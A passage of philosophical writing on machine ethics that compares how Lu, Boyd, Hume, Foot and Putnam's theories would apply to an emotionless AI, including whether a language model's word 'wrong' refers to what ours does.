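None of Lu's conditions requires consciousness or feeling, though Lu leaves open whether full moral agency does. On Lu's account, then, a machine as cold as Harman's aliens could have an ethics of its own. Hume would have said that the machine had principles but no morality, because it would never feel approval. Lu also argues that many theories about the nature of ethics are human-centred and may need substantial revision before they apply to AI. Boyd's theory is a clear case, because it explains "good" in terms of what meets human needs.

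Boyd, Hume and Foot also use the word "natural" differently. Boyd means the world that science studies, which includes a machine's dispositions as much as ours. Hume sometimes contrasts natural sentiments with those that come from education and convention, and a machine that gets all its dispositions from training would have no natural sentiments in that sense. For Foot, what is natural to a creature belongs to its life form, and an ordinary machine may not have one. So a machine's indifference to suffering could be natural in Boyd's sense even if a company had chosen it and could remove it the next day. If the machine's approval settled what was good for it, as on the flexible version of Hume's view, the company could make indifference good by training the machine to approve of it.

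A language model also differs from the twins in that it learns moral words from human writing. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community that included people who could. By the same reasoning, a cold machine's word "wrong" might refer to the same thing as ours. If so, the machine would be telling the truth when it said that cruelty is wrong, even though that fact didn't motivate it. If it then spent centuries talking mainly to other machines, and their needs changed how they all used "wrong", the word might gradually come to mean something else.
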